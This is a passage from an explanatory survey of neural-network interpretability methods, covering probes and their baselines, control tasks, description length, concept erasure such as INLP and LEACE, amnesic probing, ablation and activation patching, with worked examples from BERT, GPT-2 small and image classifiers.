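A probe can find the correct label in a network's activations even when the network outputs the wrong one. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model had to pick the right value from about 50 candidates. On trials where it chose wrongly, a linear probe on its final layer found the correct value 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance. Testing whether a network uses the information a probe finds requires interventions.

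A probe meant to detect truth might detect only the network's confidence. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tests this on the half of the questions each language model was most confident about. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the models got 39% of these wrong. Probes separated true from false better than the models' confidence did, with a median advantage in AUROC of 0.18 for one kind of probe and 0.30 for another. On a second dataset, logistic probes beat confidence in all fifteen models, but difference-of-means probes did so in only eleven.

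When a probe is trained to predict a feature, its mistakes can be informative. Harding imagines that BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes this to BERT representing "waltzes" as a verb. A probe that usually predicts the correct part of speech but predicts "verb" here would support that explanation, though the error could also come from the probe alone.

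### Baselines

A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret without a baseline. The simplest way to get one is to shuffle the training labels, leave the activations and test labels unchanged, and fit the probe again. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed between 49.8% and 50.2%. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that this comparison rules out scores due to the balance of labels or to the fitting procedure alone. The test is weak, because a probe for a property that was easy to predict from the input would also pass it.

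A stricter comparison uses the same network with random weights. When Alain and Bengio probed an untrained classifier of handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers, improving most after the first ReLU. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) explains more generally that, with enough random nonlinear features, a linear probe can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. So an accurate linear probe does not prove that training gave the property a direction of its own.

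The baseline can also show that training mattered. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), probes on a language model had a median accuracy of 65.3% before training and 99.8% at the first trained checkpoint. But after training, probes reached 99% or more on about 145 of the 164 properties, so accuracy could no longer rank layers or checkpoints.

Investigators can also compare a probe with a model fitted to the input alone, because a hidden layer may simply pass its input along. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* fits such a model to short strings of characters from the text. *Distinguishing probabilistic from non-probabilistic neural representations* reports networks whose hidden layers encoded the correct probabilities for a task, although the networks did little more than restate their inputs.

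### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also memorise. Hewitt and Liang studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. There were 45 possible tags, but most words have one tag they usually take, so a probe could do well by identifying the word and recalling its tag. To measure how well probes memorise, Hewitt and Liang gave each word a random tag and kept it the same in every sentence. A probe can learn this control task only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

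| Probe | Representation | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

The large nonlinear probe was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on the real tags, but it could memorise far more random tags. Reducing its hidden layer to ten units barely reduced its accuracy and made it more selective. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably make them more selective.

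Selectivity also changes which layer looks best. Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, which barely beat those on the untrained layers, but probes on layer 2 are clearly the most selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from layer 2, so a probe there has to rely more on part-of-speech information. Selectivity can rise simply because memorising has become harder, so this result doesn't show that layer 2 encodes parts of speech better.

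*Probing via Prompting* (2022) makes a related objection. The control task is supposed to measure the probe alone, but a probe can recall a word's random tag only if the representation identifies the word. The paper's own probe, which uses a prompt to get the tag from a language model, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags. Selectivity would rank it worst of the probes compared, but another test in the same paper ranked it best.

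The control also has to account for any shortcut available to the probe. In a chain of written reasoning, the position of a step may predict its label, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels only among steps at the same position. The real probes' average AUROC exceeded the controls' by 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another. For an image classifier, the control would need to assign random labels to something that recurs across photographs, such as the location or the camera.

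Researchers still use selectivity despite these difficulties. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use it to measure how decodable twelve properties are throughout the training of two language models.

### Description length

Another way to expose memorising is to count how much data the probe needs. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels and a receiver who has only the activations. They measure how many bits the sender needs to communicate the labels. One of their two methods, the online code, works like this:

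1. The sender transmits the first t₁ labels without a probe, at log₂ K bits each for K classes.
2. Both sides train the same probe on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent, and the process repeats until no labels are left.

The total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activations, labels in earlier blocks)

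where the sum runs over the labels after the first block. For 1,000 yes-or-no labels, the first 100 cost 100 bits. If the probe trained on those needs 0.5 bits per label for the next 100, they add 50 bits. If the retrained probe needs 0.2 bits for each of the remaining 800, they add 160. The total is 310 bits, compared with 1,000 for a sender without a probe. A property that the probe learned only near the end would cost much more, even if the final accuracy was the same.

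Voita and Titov applied this to the part-of-speech task and its control, using a nonlinear probe with two hidden layers. Layer 0 contains ELMo's word vectors before the network adds any context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
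| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe predicted the random tags more accurately than the real ones, but encoding the random tags took almost twice as many bits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer. Accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. Description length also separates trained from untrained networks more clearly than accuracy does. In another part-of-speech experiment, accuracy at layer 1 was 97.8% with trained weights and 95.7% with random ones, but the description lengths were 192 and 294 kilobits.

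Description length and selectivity rank ELMo's layers differently. The real tags have a shorter code at layer 1, but selectivity is higher at layer 2. Any regularity that makes the tags easier to learn, including word identity, shortens the code, whereas selectivity is meant to discount word identity. Before choosing a measure, an investigator has to decide whether word identity should count.

### Simple or powerful probes

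These methods lead many researchers to prefer simple probes. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex. A probe's expected loss gives only a lower bound on how much information the representation contains about a property, and a better probe gives a tighter one. They see no sense in asking whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has merely learned the task, because the probe can learn the task only from information in the representation.

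They accept that BERT's vectors then cannot tell us more about a sentence than the sentence itself does. So they measure how much information a vector h adds to a control c(h) that keeps only the identity of the word:

gain = I(T; h) − I(T; c(h))

Here T is the linguistic property. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher than the control's in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations between words, BERT provided at most 12% more information than the control. Much of the accuracy of part-of-speech probes evidently comes from the words themselves.

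Pimentel and colleagues are right about how to estimate the information present. But explaining a decision also requires knowing whether later layers could use the information in its current form, and an unlimited probe cannot show that. Xu and colleagues define usable information as the information that a stated family of predictors can extract. Suppose a representation consists of two independent signs, each equally likely to be plus or minus, and the property is whether they agree. The representation contains 1 bit of information about the property. A linear probe can extract none of it, while a probe that multiplies the signs can extract all of it.

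Under this definition, the linearly usable information about a property equals the property's entropy minus the loss of the best linear probe, though the total information could be higher. For linear regression with a fixed amount of noise, usable information is proportional to R². Xu and colleagues also prove limits on the error of such estimates. For a bounded family of linear predictors, quadrupling the data halves this limit. More complex families generally need more data for the same guarantee.

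*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) shows how much the choice of probe can matter. The researchers took a network's representations of atomic structures and removed everything that a linear model could predict from chemical composition. They then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what was left. A ridge probe had an R² of about −0.003, but boosted decision trees reached 0.68 to 0.95 by rebuilding composition from its remaining nonlinear traces. The trees found information that was present, but it would be a mistake to credit their score to the geometry of the atoms, which the remaining activations were supposed to isolate.

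Linear probes can be too weak, however, because the later layers of a network are nonlinear. When Hewitt and Liang predicted which word in a sentence another word depends on, a probe with two hidden layers was 93.9% accurate, compared with 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the closest equivalent of a linear one. For choosing among nonlinear probes, *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes that rotating, stretching or shifting the activations should not change what a family of probes can express. Linear and quadratic probes meet this standard, but small decision trees that test one unit at a time do not, because a rotation can spread a feature over many units.

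A failed probe shows only that one type of predictor could not find the property at one layer and token position with the available data. Another type may do better. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered grammatical structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. The information may also be at another token, or the probe may have had too few training examples. *Excess Separability* (2026) therefore treats a negative result as weak evidence that the information is absent.

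More tests can strengthen that evidence. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* (2026) probes the final token of each caption for spatial relations in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. A linear model given only which words the caption contained scored 0.359 on the paper's measure of spatial information, and no probe on the final token reached this score at any layer. A nonlinear probe outperformed the linear one in early layers, scoring up to 0.214, but this advantage disappeared by layer 10. The researchers also probed the word that expresses the relation, and concluded that the final token had lost the relation rather than stored it in a nonlinear form.

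## Removing information to see whether the decision changes

An investigator can test whether a network uses a feature that a probe can read, such as a photograph's background, by removing the feature from the representation and checking whether the classification changes. Researchers call this an ablation. The simplest ablations remove single units, but removing a feature spread over many units requires first finding the directions that represent it.

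### What to put in a unit's place

The next layer multiplies every unit's value by a weight, so an ablated unit still needs some value. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, describe three common replacements:

- Zero ablation sets the value to 0.
- Mean ablation sets it to the unit's average over a dataset.
- Resample ablation copies the value from another input, chosen at random.

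Zero ablation treats 0 as a neutral value, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect this. A ReLU unit that is inactive on most images does often have the value 0. But if a unit's value is near 3 on every image, setting it to 0 gives it a value it never takes and removes its constant part as well as its variation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction between constant part and variation for attention heads, the parallel parts of a transformer's attention block. Mean ablation removes only the variation, but the average may be a value that no real input produces. Resampling uses real values, but may combine them with the rest of the representation in ways that never occur.

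Choosing mean ablation or resampling can change the conclusion about a single image. Suppose that the toy bird classifier's background unit is 1.2 in half the photographs and −1.2 in the rest. Mean ablation again gives the lakeside landbird a margin of −1.5 and changes its label. With resampling, the margin is 0.9 in half the draws and −3.9 in the other half, so the label changes in only half of them. The average margin is still −1.5 because only a weighted sum follows the unit. In earlier layers, where nonlinear steps follow, the average margin under resampling can differ from the margin under mean ablation.

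Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can do damage. It deletes information that the network needed, and it may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Only deletion measures the unit's importance. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they search for the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss of the ablated network, measured against the original network's predictions

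A component's output can be replaced with whatever does the least damage on average without depending on the current input. One test of this used GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct next word is "John". For the median attention head or MLP block, this replacement did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with those three usual methods therefore came from the replacement values.

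Zero ablation can do less damage than mean ablation, as Morcos, Barrett and colleagues found in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 (*On the importance of single directions for generalization*, 2018). Zeros can also make an explanation look better than it is. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) kept only the parts of a language model that supposedly produced a prediction and replaced all the others. The prediction survived in 33% of cases when the replacements were zeros and in 3% when they were resampled values. Much of what the model computes at a position counts against the predicted token, and the zeros removed that too.

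### Units that respond to one class

A unit that responds strongly to one class looks like an obvious part of the explanation for that class. Morcos and colleagues tested this in three image classifiers: a small network for handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

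where μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over the other classes. A unit that averages 3 for pelicans and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. They then set units to zero one at a time (whole channels, in the two larger networks) and recorded how much the test loss rose.

More selective units were not consistently more important, as measured by the harm from removing them. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and harm was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so less selective units tended to matter more there. In the ImageNet network, removing selective channels did no more harm than removing others.

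However, overall loss is a poor measure of the importance of a unit that helps identify only one class in a thousand. In a reply, *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports that removing one unit tends to reduce accuracy significantly on a few classes while hardly changing overall accuracy. The unit's selectivity predicted these class-specific losses reasonably well.

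Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, removed whole groups of units and compared the damage with what probes could read from the same groups. For each class and layer, they sorted the units into a four-by-four grid by selectivity for the class and average activity, with the same number of units in each cell. They fitted a linear probe to each cell, then set its units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. They tested 50 classes in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and eight classes in three other networks.

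In all four networks, removing the cell with the most selective and most active units did the most damage. Removing it from AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, but "junco", a bird, never fell by more than 60, whichever cell was removed from whichever layer. Probes did well on a wider range of cells, including those whose units responded much more to other classes than to the target. Removing those units did not affect recognition of the target class.

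That last result may be partly due to zero ablation. A unit that responds mainly to other classes often has an activation near zero on images of the target class, so setting it to zero changes little, even if its low activation contributes to the classification. Mean ablation would test this by raising the unit's activation.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that none of these experiments shows whether a network had to learn selective units in the first place. An experiment described in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) tested this by penalising selectivity during training. The networks did not need selectivity, and some performed better without it. This result doesn't show whether a network that did learn selective units relies on them.

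### Projecting out a property

To remove a property that lies along unknown directions, an investigator can use probes to find them. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, call their procedure iterative nullspace projection (INLP). For a yes-or-no property, it works like this:

1. Fit a linear probe for the property and take its weight vector w.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along w: h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w.
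3. Now w · h′ = 0 for every input, so this probe gives them all the same answer. Fit a new probe to the projected representations.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common value.

The nullspace of a probe is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. Step 2 moves each representation to the nearest point in that set. One round is rarely enough, because several directions may each partly predict the property. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds to word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85.0%.

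Each round removes at least one dimension, along with other information. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) achieved similar protection against linear classifiers with a single projection along the difference between the class means, and disturbed the remaining space less.

*LEACE* (2023) proves that if every value of a property has the same mean representation, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess at that property, and that the converse also holds. The first part follows from the convexity of losses such as cross-entropy, which makes a linear predictor's average loss on a class at least its loss at the class mean. If all the means coincide, the predictor gives the same output at each of them, so it cannot do better than a constant.

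Many edits can make the means equal. The method that gives the paper its name, least-squares concept erasure, changes the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average representation, and W is a whitening matrix, which rescales the data so that every direction has the same variance and no two directions are correlated. P projects onto the directions that covary with the property after whitening, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. For a yes-or-no property, and if the covariance matrix Σ of the representations has an inverse, this simplifies to

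r(h) = h − s · (sᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)) / (sᵀΣ⁻¹s)

where s lists each unit's covariance with the property. There are no probes to fit and no rounds to repeat.

The guarantee covers only linear predictors with convex losses. A nonlinear probe may still recover the property, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that even a linear score can have an AUROC above chance when the class means are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for images without water. For images with water, it is 1 three quarters of the time and −3 otherwise. Both groups have a mean of 0, but the AUROC is 75%.

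Meeting the guarantee can also mean removing more than an investigator wants. In the version of the bird data where wing and background values are 1 or −1 and match in 95% of images, setting the background to 0 would not be enough, because a probe could still predict the old background value from the wings. If eye colour is unrelated to both, LEACE therefore also subtracts 0.9 times the old background value from the wing value. The lakeside landbird goes from (−1.5, 1.2, 0.8) to (−2.58, 0, 0.8), with a margin of −2.58, whereas removing only the water gave −1.5. For a typical landbird on land, with wings and background both at −1, the wing value shrinks to −0.1.

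If the eraser is fitted to data in which bird and background match half the time, it changes only the background. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* also examines SPLINCE, a variant that can be used when balanced data are unavailable. SPLINCE gives the same linear guarantee while preserving the covariance between the representation and the task label.

### Amnesic probing

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by erasing it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to remove six linguistic properties from BERT's last layer, one at a time, and measured how well BERT could still predict words. The properties were fine-grained parts of speech, coarse-grained parts of speech, grammatical dependency relations, named entities (such as people and places), the starts of phrases, and the ends of phrases. As a control, they removed as many random directions as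 INLP had removed.

In the main test, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its predictions were right 94% of the time before any information was removed.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relations | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
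| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Phrase starts | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Phrase ends | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probe accuracy did not predict how much removing a property hurt word prediction. The rank correlation was about 0.09, though six properties are too few for a precise estimate. Probes could identify phrase boundaries accurately, yet removing that information slightly improved word prediction. Like eye colour in the bird classifier, a property can be easy to detect and still get little weight in the final step. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. When they hid the word to be predicted, removing the boundary information lowered accuracy by about one point.

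When the word was hidden, the drop in accuracy from removing information about coarse parts of speech also varied greatly between kinds of words. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0% to 4.3%, but accuracy on nouns fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%. The network predicted words like "rotate" and "say" in place of words like "and" and "of". So a property can matter much more for some of a network's decisions than for others.

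To erase dependency relations, INLP removed 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors. Almost any removal of that size would ruin word prediction, and removing random directions accounts for all but about 5 of the 87 points lost in the table. Removing fine-grained parts of speech lowered accuracy by 44 points more than removing random directions did, which is much better evidence that BERT uses parts of speech.

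*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of these experiments, and INLP failed the control in two of them. The table shows word prediction after each removal, with the result of removing the same number of random directions in brackets.

| Property removed | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
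| Dependency relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
| Parts of speech, fine | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

Mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45 directions and passed the control every time. Their results support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but the effects are far smaller than with INLP. For dependency relations, the loss was about 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE.

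A random control may not reveal the loss of features that correlate with the property, because random directions are unlikely to contain them. As a second control, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back as extra inputs and retrained the final step. If accuracy fell only because the property was missing, it should recover. It did for coarse parts of speech (97.3%), but it reached only 73.8% for dependency relations. Even full recovery is not conclusive, since the retraining alone can raise accuracy.

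### When removal changes nothing

If removing information lowers performance much more than the random control does, that is good evidence that the network uses the information. If performance doesn't drop, that is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it, because the network may hold the same information twice. Suppose an output is max(h₁, h₂) and both units have the value 1. Setting either unit alone to 0 leaves the output at 1, so testing one unit at a time would make it seem that neither matters, even though setting both to 0 lowers the output to 0.

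Morcos and colleagues point out that training with dropout can lead a network to store the same information in several directions, which protects it against the loss of random units.

In transformers, other parts of the network may also change their behaviour after an ablation. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study this self-repair in the GPT-2 small task with two names. Three attention heads do much of the copying of the correct name to the output. Removing all three reduces the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads take over. Barez and colleagues define a component's necessity as the share of performance lost without it, and by that measure these heads score only about 0.11. Removing them together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

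Gong and colleagues look for backups by ablating each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the main heads:

growth = effect of removing u when S is already gone − effect of removing u when S is present

Here u is the candidate, S is the set of main heads, and each effect is the size of the change in the output distribution. In the max example, where S contains only h₁, removing h₂ has no effect while h₁ is present and an effect of 1 after h₁ is removed. Removing an irrelevant unit has no effect in either case.

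This score separated the eight known backups from the other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of the main heads in particular. To confirm that the heads with the highest growth carry out the repair, the researchers held those heads' outputs at their original values while removing the main heads. The margin then fell sharply. However, the method requires a known set of main heads, and finding no backups does not rule out redundancy elsewhere.

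Later layers can also rebuild a property from what an eraser leaves behind. After Elazar and colleagues removed coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible to the model, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. *LEACE* deals with this by erasing the property at every layer. It fits the erasers in layer order because each erasure changes what the next layer receives.

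Erasing parts of speech in this way raised the prediction loss of LLaMA 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing random directions left the loss at 0.69. SAL, an older eraser with the same linear guarantee, raised it to 3.24. Using only SAL would have made the effect of parts of speech seem more than twice as large.

### Completeness and selectivity

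An edit that leaves some of the property in place makes the network's reliance on that property look too small, while an edit that damages other information makes the reliance look too large. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measure these two faults separately in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They use validation probes, which they train on different data from the probes that guide the edit. In the validation data, the property under test and the other properties are independent, so information about one does not help a probe predict another.

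For a property with k possible values, a complete removal should leave the probe with equal probabilities for all of them:

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) · δ(P_after, uniform)

The distance δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. If a probe gives "singular" a probability of 80% after the edit and "plural" 20%, δ is 0.3 and completeness is 0.4. Selectivity here has nothing to do with class selectivity or with Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. It measures how little the probe's answer about some other property changes:

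selectivity = 1 − δ(P_after, P_before) / m

where m is the largest distance possible from P_before. If the probability of one of two values falls from 90% to 70%, selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.9 = 0.78. Canby and colleagues call the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity the edit's reliability. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness keeps its reliability low.

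They tested this on BERT's choice of verb in sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door". The edit targets whether the subject is singular or plural and should not affect the number of the nearby noun, "keys". In the last layer, at the edit strength that gave the best reliability, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78. A completeness of 0.33 means that, on average, a probe still gives one of the two values a probability of about 83% after the edit.

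A related method, AlterRep, uses the same kind of probes as INLP but pushes the representation towards the opposite value instead of removing the property. Its completeness was 1.00 and its selectivity 0.72. Stronger edits tend to increase completeness but reduce selectivity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) raises the same concern about nonlinear edits, which can affect more of a property but may also do more damage to other information in the representation.

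INLP's low completeness is consistent with what INLP and LEACE achieve against linear predictors. Those results concern new probes fitted after the edit, whereas Canby and colleagues fitted their validation probes to unedited representations. BERT's later layers do not adapt to the edit either, so a fixed probe is in one way the more relevant test. But such a probe was not trained on representations without number, so its confident answers may be arbitrary. Canby and colleagues suspect that this difficulty affects removal in general. In an English sentence, "boy" can be changed to "boys", but no version of the sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so no real input shows what a correct removal would look like.

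## Swapping information between two inputs

An investigator who cannot find a neutral value for a feature can use its value from another input. Take grammatical number. Sentences about "boy" and "boys" are equally natural, so the investigator can replace the singular value inside the network with the plural one and check whether the verb changes from "is" to "are". Researchers call this activation patching or an interchange intervention. Unlike resample ablation, which copies values from a randomly chosen input, activation patching uses an input that differs in a known way, so the investigator can predict the new answer.

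### Patching step by step

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the procedure with two sentences for a language model to complete. The source, "The Eiffel Tower is in", supplies the replacement, and the base, "The Colosseum is in", receives it.

1. Run the network on the source and save its activations.
2. Run it on the base and record the answer, "Rome".
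3. Run it on the base again, but replace one part of the representation with the saved values of the same part. The part can be a unit, a token's vector, an attention head's output or a whole layer.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual and compare the new answer with the old one.

If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced part matters for recalling where the landmark is. Smaller effects need a number. If m is the margin between the two answers, a common choice is

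recovery = (m_base − m_patched) / (m_base − m_source)

This is 0 if the patch changes nothing and 1 if it moves the margin all the way to the source's value.

In the toy bird classifier, the base can be the lakeside landbird, with h = (−1.5, 1.2, 0.8) and a margin of 0.9. The source is the same bird in front of a forest, with h = (−1.5, −1.2, 0.8) and a margin of −3.9. Copying the background unit's value from the source into the base gives a margin of −3.9 and a recovery of 1. Copying either of the other units changes nothing, because their values are the same in both photographs.

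The result is much harder to interpret if the source differs in several ways. If the source is a waterbird in a forest, h is (1.5, −1.2, 0.8) and the margin is −0.9. Copying the background gives a recovery of 2.67, and copying the wings gives −1.67. The scores add up to 1, but neither is a sensible share of the difference, because the wings and the background push the margin in opposite directions.

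A well-chosen pair can also rule out that the patch simply copies the source's answer. Makelov and colleagues studied the GPT-2 small task with two names, using pairs such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" and the same text with the first two names swapped. The correct answer to both is "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model detects whether the repeated name came first or second, then suppresses the name in that position. If a patch transfers this position from one sentence to the other, the model should suppress "Mary" and answer "John", which is not its answer to either sentence without the patch.

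The result also depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose again that an output is max(h₁, h₂), with both units at 1 for input A and at 0 for input B. Copying h₁ from A into B raises the output from 0 to 1, fully recovering A's value. Copying h₁ from B into A leaves the output at 1, because h₂ is still 1. So h₁ is enough to produce the output, but A's output does not depend on h₁ alone.

Researchers measure success either by how far the margin moves or by how often the answer changes. Makelov and colleagues prefer the margin, because a network may spread one signal over several components, none of which can change the answer alone. In the names task, the average margin was about 3.5. A patch that halves it doesn't change the answer, but three such patches together probably would. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024)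 object that the relative change in the margin can be large even when the model's output barely changes. If the model gives one of two names a probability of 50.5% and a patch lowers this to 50.25%, the margin has halved. Researchers can avoid overlooking partial effects or overstating tiny ones by reporting both measures along with the original margin.

### Following a visual cue through the layers

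Patching one layer after another can show for how many layers a cue's influence stays where the cue entered the network. Wang and Lu did this in November 2026 with a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. On Waterbirds, the cue was the background. On UrbanCars, where the task is to tell urban from country cars, the cue was either the background or a second object in the scene, each of which matched the type of car in 95% of the training images.

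They made a second version of each image with the same bird or car but without the cue. To remove the second object in UrbanCars, they restored the scenery behind it. To remove a background cue, they replaced the background with one of the opposite type, such as land instead of water behind a bird. The new background therefore adds evidence for the other class. They kept only pairs in which the change lowered the logit of the originally predicted class by at least 0.5.

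At each layer in turn, they replaced the activations at the cue's location:

h_patched = (1 − M) ⊙ h + M ⊙ h_free

Here h comes from the original image and h_free from the cue-free one. M is 1 at the cue's location and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. In the vision transformer, a location is an image patch, and the CLS token always kept its original value. Each test started from the two unedited runs, so the replacements did not accumulate.

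Withdrawability measures how much of the cue's effect this local replacement removes:

withdrawability = (z_original − z_patched) / (z_original − z_free)

where z is the logit of the class predicted for the original image. Suppose that this logit is 4 for the original image, 1 for the cue-free image and 1.6 after the replacement. Withdrawability is then (4 − 1.6)/(4 − 1) = 0.8, so replacing the activations at the cue's location removes 80% of its effect. This is the recovery formula with one logit in place of the margin, so a change that affects both classes equally would count as an effect of the cue.

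Locality measures where the two runs differ. At each location, Wang and Lu took the length of h − h_free, and then calculated how much of the total lay at the cue's location:

locality = (sum of the lengths at the cue's location) / (sum of the lengths at all locations)

If the lengths add up to 3 at the cue's location and 1 elsewhere, locality is 0.75. A difference elsewhere shows that the cue's trace has spread, but it doesn't show that the network uses the trace there.

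Local replacement counted as no longer working once withdrawability was at most 0.2 for three layers in a row. In the example, a withdrawability of at most 0.2 means a patched logit of at least 3.4. The trace counted as spread once locality was at most half its initial value for two layers in a row. The last column includes only cases that met both criteria.

| Dataset | Network | Cases where local replacement stopped working | Median depth at which it stopped | Cases where the trace spread first |
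|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 90.8% | 61% | 84.7% |
| Waterbirds | Vision transformer | 93.1% | 57% | 88.5% |
| UrbanCars | ResNet-50 | 86.2% | 66% | 79.6% |
| UrbanCars | Vision transformer | 89.4% | 62% | 82.9% |

So the trace usually spread first, when replacing the activations at the original location could still undo much of the effect, and the replacement failed later. The thresholds somewhat favour this order, because locality only has to halve, while withdrawability has to fall to 0.2.

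Part of the result also follows from the design. If a vision transformer classifies from its CLS token alone, replacing image patches after the last block cannot affect the answer, so withdrawability must reach zero by then. But it collapsed much earlier, which the design does not require. Retraining the last layer can still reduce the cue's influence after the collapse, and Wang and Lu use withdrawability to choose where to apply their own repair, Evidence Reset.

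Several controls support the measurements. Neither substituting another background of the same type nor replacing random regions of equal size produced the same pattern. The random-region control provides little evidence about large backgrounds, because the researchers omitted cases where the cue filled more than half the image and left no room for an equal region outside it. Enlarging the replaced region delayed the failure without preventing it. When the researchers chose the new background at random instead of from the opposite type, the depths of failure for 2,312 images had a rank correlation of 0.79 with the original depths, and the median difference was 11% of the network's depth.

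### Swapping along one direction

Replacing everything at a location may transfer several properties at once. If a feature lies along a known direction v, the investigator can swap only the value along it:

h_patched = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

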